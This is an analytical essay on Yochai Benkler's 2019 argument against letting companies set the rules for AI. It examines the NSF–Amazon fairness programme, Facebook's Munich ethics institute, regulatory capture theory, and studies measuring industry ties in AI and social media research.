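# Yochai Benkler's "Don't let industry write the rules for AI" and the dispute over company influence on AI research and policy

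## What Benkler argued in 2019

The journal *Nature* published Yochai Benkler's commentary "Don't let industry write the rules for AI" in May 2019. Benkler, a Harvard law professor, was then co-director of the university's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. He argued that technology companies had gained too much power over research into AI's effects on society and over the moral standards by which people judge AI. He wanted governments to fund that research, make companies share data, and limit the seats companies hold on policy advisory panels.

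This section summarizes Benkler's argument from reports that quoted his commentary at the time. They include the Berkman Klein Center's notice *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*, and Tom Simonite's article for Wired, which the Michael Dukakis Institute republished as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*.

Companies had been publishing a great deal about ethics. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later listed examples from 2018 in The Intercept (2019): Microsoft's ethical principles in January, Facebook's bias-detection tool in May, Google's "responsible practices" in June, and IBM's own bias-detection tool in September. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, two from 2014 and sixteen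 from 2018.

### The events he pointed to

Benkler gave recent examples. Amazon was co-funding a research programme on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research. Facebook was funding an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had complained that industry's allies persuaded a European expert group not to name uses of AI that should be off limits. Google had set up an outside ethics board and closed it nine days later.

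Google announced the board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Kent Walker (2019), the company's president of global affairs, named eight members: five academics, the chief executive of a start-up working in energy and defence, and the heads of two think tanks. He said they would meet four times that year, consider matters such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and inform a published summary of the discussions. Time reported that one of the eight declined to join within a week. By then Google staff were petitioning against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Their open letter, which Fortune (2019) quoted, called her views anti-trans and anti-immigrant and accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the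 people concerned. Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 employees signed the petition. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post saying it was ending the council because it could not function as the company had wanted "in the current environment".

The episode is mixed evidence for Benkler. The protest was mainly about one member, and Google's own staff forced it to retreat in nine days, which suggests its power has limits. The board's design supports him better. Google picked the eight members and drew the agenda from its own AI Principles, published the previous June, so even a board nobody objected to would have been answering Google's questions. Walker did not mention any power for the board to stop a product.

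Critics already called such arrangements "ethics washing", meaning a display of ethical concern that serves to avoid or delay binding rules. Common Dreams quoted the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, who praised the campaigners for demanding something better than "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". Vague principles alone do not establish ethics washing, because the term implies a purpose or effect, and a company may mean the principles it publishes. Green offers two better kinds of evidence. Researchers conducting an ethnography of Silicon Valley routinely heard people at ethics events describe ethics as self-regulation needed to hold off government regulation, and company ethics boards generally lacked authority to veto projects. Green also records that Ochigame's essay, which made the bluntest charge of ethics washing, drew complaints that it left out the many scholars and activists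 who worked on ethics to resist the companies.

### How the argument runs

In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center reproduced, Benkler began by conceding that companies' input into the future of AI is "essential". As in other industries, regulators who do not know how a product works make embarrassing mistakes, and the firms that make the product have much of that knowledge.

Those firms also earn money from the practices under study. That is a conflict of interest, meaning that someone's money or position gives them a reason to judge on something other than the merits, even if they act in good faith. AIwire pointed out that Amazon's cloud division already served agencies across the federal government. The company therefore had a clear stake in any guidelines on what counts as fair AI.

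Benkler's argument depends mostly on his next claim, that companies that pay for research and sit on panels gain the power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". Framing here means influencing which questions people ask and what counts as an answer, rather than influencing a particular finding. With facial recognition, for example, a researcher can ask how to make a system equally accurate on all faces, or whether the police should have such a system at all. Excellent work on the first question can leave the second unaddressed. Ochigame complained in The Intercept that companies had steered discussion towards the first, with its technical adjustments for "bias" and "fairness".

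When a science agency puts a company's name in the title of a research programme, it lends the company some of its own standing as a neutral judge. Benkler told Wired that the NSF programme showed the industry becoming too influential over how society governs and scrutinises AI, and that government needed to rediscover its purpose as an "indispensable counterweight to industry power". He worried that an agency used to partnering with companies might stop seeing opposition to them as part of its job, as well as that Amazon might get its way on individual grants.

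### Influence on findings, influence on questions

Company funding of research raises two suspicions, which require different evidence. The cruder one is that funded researchers reach conclusions that suit the funder. The established test in medicine is to group trials of similar treatments by funder and compare the results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled such comparisons and found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported more favourable results and conclusions than studies with other sponsors. In six papers that checked whether a study's conclusions agreed with its own results, agreement was about 17 per cent less likely in the industry-sponsored studies. The pool included 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical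 Science*.

The method works because most trial reports include a funding statement and trials within one field resemble each other. Neither is true of writing on AI ethics. Green reports that many scholars of technology policy take company money without disclosing it, so an analyst could not reliably sort the papers by funding. There is also no standard experiment to repeat under two sponsors.

Reading a single paper won't reveal how an industry has framed the research. *The Science for Profit Model*, a study of how corporations influence science, describes research that may be methodologically sound but whose focus ensures that it is safe for the industry. The sugar industry is the textbook example. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* cites internal documents from 1959 to 1971 showing that the industry drew attention away from measures to reduce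 sugar intake by funding work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up dental plaque. A referee could have checked every one of the enzyme studies and found no errors.

To demonstrate framing, then, one has to compare what company-funded researchers and others study across a whole field, and see how the balance changes when the money arrives. Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence across many industries. The University of Sydney (2018) reported that 19 of the 36 articles they reviewed showed industry favouring research on products or activities it could sell. Even a clear pattern is incomplete evidence, because nobody can observe the research that a different funder would have commissioned. Internal documents can help, as they did for sugar, but they tend to become public decades late.

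Benkler's quoted sentences are mostly about framing, so a critic could not refute him even by showing that all company-funded papers on AI are honest and competent. The NSF said Amazon would have no say in choosing proposals, which addresses a worry about biased selection but leaves open who decided that fairness should be the subject.

### Regulatory capture, and where his argument is wider

The complaint that an industry writes its own rules has a long history in economics and political science, where it is known as regulatory capture. A regulated industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the outcome serves the industry at the public's expense. In the classic statement of the idea, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its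 benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler argued that firms have more reason than voters to pay attention to regulation. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few firms and costs each voter very little, so the firms organise while voters stay ignorant of it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that political scientists and historians had described it before him. They also show that his kind of evidence can easily mislead. Stigler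 found that American states with longer railway hauls permitted heavier trucks, and inferred that railways pressed for strict limits on short routes, where trucks competed with them. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks do less harm on empty roads.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong, and demonstrate that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Benkler had not shown capture by that standard in 2019, when there was little AI policy to capture. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill to make companies assess their systems for bias, had been before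 Congress for about a month.

Benkler's argument concerns an earlier stage, when researchers and ethicists are still settling what the problem is. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) links the two stages by arguing that scholars face much the same pressures as regulators. Regulators lean towards industry, he argues, because they depend on it for information, because their best future jobs are there, and because only firms follow their work closely. Similarly, an economist who wants a company's private data has to keep a reputation for treating sources nicely, and one who defends business has more consulting work to choose from. Zingales found that papers with pro-management conclusions were more likely to be published in economics journals and to be cited. He did not think economists were completely captured, because those who use government statistics or public share prices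 are freer, and those who write for a wide readership may be tempted to please an anti-business crowd instead.

Widening the idea in this way makes it harder to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, James Kwak (2016) defended the related idea that industries win friendly policies through social relationships and status as well as through money and information. He conceded that he could not easily prove it, since any regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it. Influence on a law can at least be studied by comparing drafts, but Benkler's claim about research and morals has to account for questions that nobody asked.

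### The remedies, and why governments could demand them

Benkler's proposals, as the Berkman Klein Center and AIwire quoted them, come to three demands:

- Organisations that work to make AI fair and beneficial should run on public money, submit to peer review and be transparent to civil society, and governments should invest more in independent research, meaning research whose funding, data and publication the companies under study do not control.
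- Companies should put data into properly protected databases, open to publicly funded researchers who are suitably insulated from them.
- Governments should strictly limit industry participation in policy panels.

The demand for data addresses the problem of framing most directly. An article in ProMarket on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft shows why. Academics wanted to know whether the services had contributed to a rise in fatal road accidents, but the companies did not share data that would have helped answer the question. Yet Uber had let two other economists use its proprietary data for a paper written with past and current employees. A company that shares its data with only some researchers is choosing what the public gets to learn, and public grants alone would not change that.

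Public funding also makes researchers dependent on their funder, a problem Benkler's quoted remarks do not address. Zingales's warning about scholars who keep their data sources happy covers political authorities as well as firms, and a government that buys or promotes AI has its own interests. Peer review gives some protection against bad work but does little about the choice of subject. For the panels, "strictly limited" does not specify a number. Benkler's concession that companies' input is essential suggests they should still submit evidence and answer questions. The dispute is over whether they should also help draft the conclusions.

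Benkler argued that companies would agree to this because they were losing the public's trust. Mistrust of large technology firms was growing, especially among European regulators, and he wrote that governments should use the leverage this gave them to demand data. There were signs that mistrust cost companies money. Green notes that Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, had told the US securities regulator that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances. In the same month as the commentary, San Francisco's supervisors voted to stop city agencies using facial recognition.

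However, a company worried about its reputation may be able to calm critics by publishing principles or endowing an institute, which costs far less than opening its records to outsiders and is less risky. The leverage helps only if public bodies insist on getting the data, but in 2019 the NSF was defending its arrangement with Amazon as good for American leadership in science.

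## Two funding cases: the NSF–Amazon programme and the Munich institute

Benkler's examples include the fairness programme that the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with Amazon and the ethics institute that Facebook funded at the Technical University of Munich, both of which paid university researchers. NSF published its terms, so anyone can check them against his concerns. The Munich contract was confidential, so outsiders have had to judge it from assurances and press reports.

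### The fairness programme and its awards

NSF and Amazon each committed $10 million through 2021, according to *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a 2019 Seattle Times article in Government Technology. In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) offered up to $7.6 million for six to nine projects lasting up to three years. Amazon (2019) said the partners intended to issue more calls in 2020 and 2021. In *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, the Washington think tank Brookings counted 21 projects from the first two years. NSF (2022) announced 13 more, worth up to $9.5 million.

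One team asked members of the public how an algorithm that helps decide bail should treat two racial groups. Respondents slightly preferred an algorithm with equal false positive rates, meaning that it needlessly keeps people in jail equally often in both groups, over one with equal overall accuracy. Another team set out to test crowdsourced audits, in which many users of an online service pool records of how it treated them and can detect discrimination that no single user could see. A company afraid of scrutiny would be unlikely to fund such audits, so this project counts against the cruder suspicion that Amazon's money bought only harmless research.

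### What Amazon could and could not do

In the last call, NSF (2021) did not let Amazon take part in peer review, observe it or receive proposals. Amazon got only totals, such as the number of proposals and how many fell into each rating category. Its employees and consultants could join a project only if they held their main post elsewhere and took part in that capacity. These rules address the worry that a company would pick friendly researchers or weed out hostile ones.

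Amazon's role began after NSF had chosen the winning teams. Each team received an NSF grant and a separate contract or gift from Amazon for the same project. Amazon could require reports in its own format and ask for phone calls, meetings and on-site reviews, which NSF could join. Teams also had to send someone to up to two meetings a year, one of them probably in Seattle. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta said in 2019 that Amazon would host the Seattle meeting.

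NSF told teams not to share confidential information with Amazon, and the company's researchers could advise a project only if the team agreed. Amazon could not direct the work, but it did get to know people who might later study its products. NSF also advertised Amazon's own research awards in the call. Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, called the advertisement "completely bizarre and novel".

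Researchers could patent their inventions if they gave NSF and Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free, sub-licensable licence, under which Amazon could pass the rights on to other firms. Margetta said the company would have the same rights as the federal government. Teams also had to release their code under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone build it into a closed commercial product. NSF ruled out the GNU General Public License unless both funders agreed to an exception. That licence requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code.

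All this suited Amazon, though open code also suited its competitors. The teams had to publish all results, data and software promptly, delaying only to file patents, and nothing in the call let Amazon withhold unwelcome findings.

### The terms that bear on framing

Benkler worried mainly about who decides the research questions, and on this point the programme's terms support him. NSF described the goal as trustworthy AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed", and expected the projects to "enable broadened acceptance" of AI. Any company that sells AI wants people to accept it, but acceptance is an odd aim for fairness research, because a careful study may find that people are right to reject a system.

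The entry conditions further limited who could lead a project and what it could study. The lead researcher needed expertise in computer science, and the project had to show "computational innovation". NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a section on embedding the work in real systems. A legal scholar studying whether the police should use facial recognition at all could have joined a team but would have struggled to lead one.

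Researchers could still propose critical work, since NSF invited research on accountability and on the theoretical limits of fairness, including proofs that certain definitions of fairness contradict each other. The wording of the call also does not prove that Amazon chose its slant. NSF's computer science directorate, which helped lead the programme, exists to fund computer science and might have written much the same call without Amazon.

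The titles of the 2022 awards do not settle the matter. They cover speech recognition, machine translation, graduate admissions and risk scores in juvenile justice, and none refers to whether anyone should use a system at all. But it is hard to tell from a title what a team will conclude. A Harvard project on a "normative economic approach" to fairness, for example, could have gone in several directions.

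Weber also raised a problem that rules on peer review cannot fix. Researchers who examine Amazon's products may want to refuse its money to avoid a conflict of interest. But the two funders intended to support every selected project jointly, and the call describes no way to accept only the NSF's share. These researchers would have to give up funding from a federal programme devoted to their subject.

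The example was plausible. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had recently found that Amazon's facial-recognition service, Rekognition, was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's systems at identifying the gender of female and darker-skinned faces, and Amazon had disputed their methods. Nobody can know how many researchers stayed away from the programme.

The 2019 terms, in force when Benkler wrote, were the same as the 2021 terms on peer review, reports, site visits, licensing, publication and the "readily accepted" aim, but looser on personal contact. In 2019 NSF set no limits on applicants with ties to Amazon, and the company could offer teams prototypes, computing infrastructure and support related to its internal research. By 2021 Amazon could only refer teams to publicly available software and similar help, and NSF required a lead researcher with computer science expertise, which it had previously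 only expected.

### NSF's reply and the Brookings defence

NSF answered Benkler in an email that AIwire published. The agency argued that partnerships bring pressing real-world problems to university researchers and move open results into the marketplace faster. It expected the work to produce open-source tools and public datasets that could benefit many other companies and agencies. It also cited its rules for selection and for advice from Amazon's researchers.

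The reply is accurate about the terms it covers, but it leaves out Amazon's reports and its licence, and it does not discuss how research questions are framed. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF recommended the kind of framing that Benkler feared, arguing that "framing research questions in terms of real-world data and systems" would let technology companies apply the results quickly.

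A Brookings article defended the programme while the last call for proposals was open. Its author saw no reason to believe NSF had lost its independence. None of the grant winners the author contacted had concerns about the selection, and engineering help from Amazon was optional. The author noticed the "readily accepted" wording and acknowledged that large technology companies would gain enormously from greater public trust in AI, but still thought the arrangement was better than companies paying academics directly.

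The article also sees a practical benefit in involving a company, because the company may use the work it funds. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and her co-authors had advocated a measure of fairness, and Amazon had built it into its cloud service, making it much easier for working data scientists to apply.

Brookings disclosed at the foot of the article that NSF and Amazon both donate to it, and stated that no donation had influenced the findings. Brookings therefore had a conflict of interest of the kind the article assessed. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the main factual claims match NSF's published terms. The interviews are weaker evidence because people who won grants are the least likely to object to how NSF chose them, and Weber was worried about those who would not apply.

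The budget figures in the article also raise the question of why NSF needed Amazon. NSF's share of the programme was about $3.3 million a year. For 2021 it requested $868 million for AI, broadly defined, and Congress approved all of it. Brookings thought it would be easy to persuade policymakers to spend a further $5 million to $10 million a year on fairness. By then NSF could probably have covered Amazon's half with public money, as Benkler wanted. That would have been harder in 2019, because the proposed budget for 2020 would have cut the agency by more than $1 billion.

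### The Munich institute

In January 2019, Facebook announced its support for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Quiñonero Candela, in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, put the initial grant at $7.5 million over five years. German documents give the figure as €6.5 million.

The institute's director, Christoph Lütge, was already a professor of business ethics at the university. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), he said "clear statements" on paper left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked. No Facebook employees would sit on its advisory board. The money would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts instead of permanent professors, so the institute would be under less pressure to win repeat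 funding and to avoid antagonising Facebook.

Temporary contracts can reduce a funder's influence in one way and increase it in another. A university that must keep paying a professor after a grant ends has a reason to court the funder. But a young researcher whose contract is running out also has reasons to avoid trouble, as does a director whose institute began with one company's money.

Quiñonero Candela, who directed applied machine learning at Facebook, also wrote that the company looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals". Commenting on proposals is far weaker than vetoing them, but NSF did not let Amazon see proposals at all.

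In January 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of Bavaria's parliament, asked how the university would secure the institute's independence. The state's science ministry replied that Facebook had attached no conditions and could have no influence (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019). In July she asked for the wording of the contract between Facebook and the university. The ministry admitted that it did not have the exact text, but repeated the assurance on the university's word (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019).

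Answering questions from the Left party, the German federal government said that it had no information about the agreement and that protecting academic freedom was the university's job (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019).

German newspapers later reported some of the contract's terms. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* covered doubts about the institute's independence, and Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University, wrote about the secret contract in *Der Tagesspiegel*. According to the press reports, Facebook could stop paying at any time after its first instalment. The contract also named Lütge as head of the institute, and the university needed Facebook's written approval to appoint anyone else.

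Each clause is ordinary by itself, since funders often pay in instalments and often back a project because of the person who leads it. Together, though, the clauses gave Facebook a say over who ran the institute and gave that person a reason to keep the company content, even if Facebook never commented on a study. The clauses show that Facebook had this power, but it would take other evidence to show that Facebook used it.

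TUM publicly described the money as a "financial gift" and support "without further specifications". At the official opening in October 2019, covered in AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019), it again called the €6.5 million a donation free of conditions. That may be true of research topics, since the ministry had relayed the university's assurance that the institute set its own priorities, but it cannot be literally true if Facebook had to approve a new director. The university could have published such a clause and defended it as ordinary. Because it kept the contract confidential, nobody outside could check its assurances.

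Critics in Germany thought Facebook had got what it paid for before any research began. Chris Köver, in the Netzpolitik article *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), called the funding a successful marketing measure. Lütge called it a "win-win situation". He told Times Higher Education that a company may legitimately improve its reputation this way if the research also makes algorithms fairer or safer, and that Facebook could not simply give the money and then ignore the findings. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology warned universities about ethics washing, but said she did not know enough about the institute to judge it.

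Facebook's five-year grant was due to end around 2024. Lütge and the company said in 2019 that the institute would look for other backers. It is unclear who has funded it since.

### The two designs compared

| | NSF–Amazon programme | Munich institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects projects | NSF, through peer review closed to Amazon | The institute, working with an advisory board; Facebook planned to comment on proposals |
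| Who can stop the money | Each funder manages its own award; the call has no terms for ending Amazon's share | Facebook, at any time after the first payment, according to press reports |
| Who owns the results | The researchers, with a free licence for NSF and Amazon | Unknown, because the contract is confidential |
| What is published | The programme's terms, and all results, data and software | General assurances; the institute planned to publish research, but no public document obliges it to |

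NSF's design is much stronger than the Munich institute's on selection and publication, because a public agency stood between the company and the researchers and set the rules before anyone applied. The difference is smaller on money, since a team that lost Amazon's support would have kept its NSF grant but still faced a budget shortfall. Outsiders can't easily tell how large that shortfall would have been because, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the listed budgets cover only the agency's own share.

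Neither arrangement met Benkler's demand for data, because neither required the company to open its records. Amazon could point researchers to software and computing, and Facebook said it might share "insights, tools, and industry expertise". Anyone who wanted to know how these companies' products treated people still had to ask permission or, like Raji and Buolamwini, test them from outside.

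## What studies show about company influence on research

The Amazon and Facebook agreements show how two contracts divided power between a company and researchers, but not how common such ties are or whether they change what academics study. Several groups of researchers have since tried to measure both.

### Company money among AI ethics professors

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, studied 267 computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants and awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Amazon and Facebook. Forty-nine of the professors had published on AI ethics or fairness since 2015. The funding of 16 was unclear. Of the other 33, 19 (58 per cent) had taken company money at some point in their careers, or 39 per cent of all 49. Adding company jobs, internships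 and support during graduate study raised the count to 32 of the 33.

The last figure counts even a single student internship as a tie. A grant does not show bias, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Companies also do not seem to have singled out ethicists. Among professors working on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had company grants, again 58 per cent.

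Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the money matters anyway, because professors who need grants have a reason to pick subjects that companies will pay for, even if nobody intends this. They support this argument by comparing it to the tobacco industry's funding of research. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and some went to searching for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

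A funder can steer a field this way without faking any results, as the sugar industry did with its enzyme studies. The comparison with tobacco is weaker as evidence about technology companies. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits exposed their internal documents, but Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove any such intention by technology companies. They also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to establish than a death from smoking.

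### An audit that the company paid for

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) looks closely at one case, an audit of the company pymetrics published in 2021 by FAccT, a leading academic conference on the harms of algorithms. Pymetrics makes software that gives job applicants tasks and scores them by their similarity to an employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University tested the software and found that it met an American guideline on job discrimination, under which every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

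Pymetrics had funded the university team and set the scope of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The published paper disclosed all this, but the conference's reviewers read submissions without authors' names and may not have known. One of the university authors also sat on the conference's executive committee. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

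Young and colleagues doubt that the audit paper would have appeared if the software had failed. They cannot show this, and the paper states that the company did not alter the methods or results. Their criticism of the audit's scope is stronger. The audit established that the software met one legal threshold but did not consider whether employers should rank applicants by their resemblance to existing staff. Benkler worried about this kind of framing. Yet the auditors could read the source code only because pymetrics let them, so a team that refused the company's terms would have learned less about how the software worked.

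Young and colleagues wanted a registry of research funding for the whole field of computing. FAccT itself introduced more detailed funding disclosures in 2022.

### What companies' own researchers study

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) used about six million papers from 2010 to 2022 to make the kind of field-wide comparison that can reveal framing. The researchers trained software to identify work on "responsible AI", meaning the ethical and social effects of the technology, and it was right 92 per cent of the time in a check of 500 papers. Of 519 firms that had published on AI, 34.5 per cent had published anything on responsible AI.

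The researchers then compared 391 responsible-AI papers written only by company staff with 10,408 written only by university staff. The company papers concentrated on bias, technical measures of fairness, and ways to explain models' outputs. University authors wrote more about human rights, accountability and consequences for society. Company and university papers at general AI conferences covered largely similar themes, so the gap seems specific to research on ethics.

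This is fairly good evidence that companies prefer questions with technical answers. But it concerns their employees, so it can't show whether company grants push professors toward the same kind of question. The sample also leaves out reports that companies publish on their own websites.

The same study contains the best argument for letting companies take part. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at three responsible-AI conferences had an author from industry, and six had only industry authors. If the field had excluded these researchers, it would have lost some of its most influential work. The citation counts won't reassure people who worry about companies setting the agenda, because they also show how much influence industry has on the field.

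### How influence could work without dishonesty

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a company can affect a body of research even when every scientist in it behaves honestly. In one, called "industrial selection", a company funds those in a varied pool of researchers whose methods already tend to suit it, and doesn't interfere with their work. Nobody changes their mind, but the funded researchers publish more, win promotion and train the next generation.

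Another form of influence is "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for sound research on other causes of a problem. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of how to nudge users away from sharing false stories. Such work may be useful, but it draws attention to users' behaviour and away from the design of the feed.

Control of the data gives companies a further advantage. For the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on studies of its platforms, and the team registered its plans in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study period. The reviewers did not know about these measures, and advance registration can't protect a study from platform changes that only the company knows about.

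The paper argues from examples, some less convincing than others. It contrasts a lenient statistical test that Meta used to look for a benefit of Facebook with a stricter one used in the election studies, which looked for harms. But the lenient test comes from a 2010 paper, and the election researchers were correcting for having tested many outcomes at once, which is good scientific practice. The paper also compares more than a thousand people who received Meta awards with only 472 academic publications that acknowledge Meta's money. People and publications are different units, so the gap suggests that some disclosures are missing but can't show how many.

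### Measuring undisclosed ties

Three months later, the same four researchers systematically measured industry ties in 295 papers from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*). They searched public records for authors who had worked for, published with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

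Researchers found company ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have learned of a tie from only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers with a declaration of no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with recent company ties, and none disclosed this.

Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any company tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support. Scientists who published most often in these journals almost always had ties. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out scientists who were already prominent.

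Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers by subject. Company ties were unusually common in work on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics. This is close to what one would expect from Benkler's argument. The researchers say they cannot tell whether companies changed what scientists studied or supported those who already preferred the safer subject.

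Their most striking estimate is that about 80 per cent of the papers had a company tie through an author, editor or reviewer. It deserves more caution than the rest because they assumed that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as the 82 reviewers they could name. They also counted one article written with a Microsoft employee as a tie, the same as years of funding. But the search missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found public records for only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

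Comparable studies of AI papers rely on the affiliations and funding that the papers state. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing. About 28 per cent had at least one author from a company, rising to more than a third in 2024. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10 per cent of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent.

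The two samples differ, but together they suggest that companies take part in AI research more through their own staff than through grants. Both methods miss funding that authors don't disclose. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conferences, did not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote their paper.

Missing disclosures matter most when academics advise on policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined an article by 17 researchers who wanted governments to have strong evidence of risk before committing to far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice-president of Meta, held company positions that the article did not list. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

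Casper and colleagues compare such calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The similar wording proves little, since people with no stake in the outcome also ask for evidence. The complaint about the omission is fair, whatever the merits of the article.

### Who pays for research on AI safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release. They had largely left research on ethics and bias to the universities.

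The study's most quoted finding is that only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when AI is in use, such as persuasion, medical advice or misinformation, but the share for university papers was only 6 per cent. Both figures come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, so the difference may mean little. Universities seem to neglect these subjects nearly as much as companies do, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation.

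Cost is probably part of the reason. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper based on computation can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Safety grants from OpenAI and the British government have mainly gone to technical research.

Benkler's proposed remedy was public funding. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind lab alone. DeepMind's budget pays for building AI as well as studying it, so the comparison overstates the gap in research on social effects. But that research is also short of money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put federal grants for studying misinformation at $267 million over the four years of the Biden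 administration, and report that the government has since been cutting or ending such programmes.

The British government's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million in February 2026. The project is the kind of public fund Benkler wanted, but like the NSF programme, it takes money from a company whose products its researchers may study.

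Companies also support outside researchers directly. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include safety evaluation, ethics and severe misuse. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a similar scheme at Anthropic that provides money, mentors and computing power, as well as broader programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

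This funding is hard to add up. The research institute FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025. Its backers, listed in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), include foundations and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that its figures for the field are often best guesses and that some money may be counted twice because funders give through one another. A researcher may not know how much of a grant originally came from a company.

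### Access to company data

The European Union has gone a long way towards the data access Benkler asked for, at least for social media. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also keep the data secure, publish their results free of charge, and study a risk to society such as harm to elections or to children. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data and can ask for changes only on limited grounds such as security or trade secrets.

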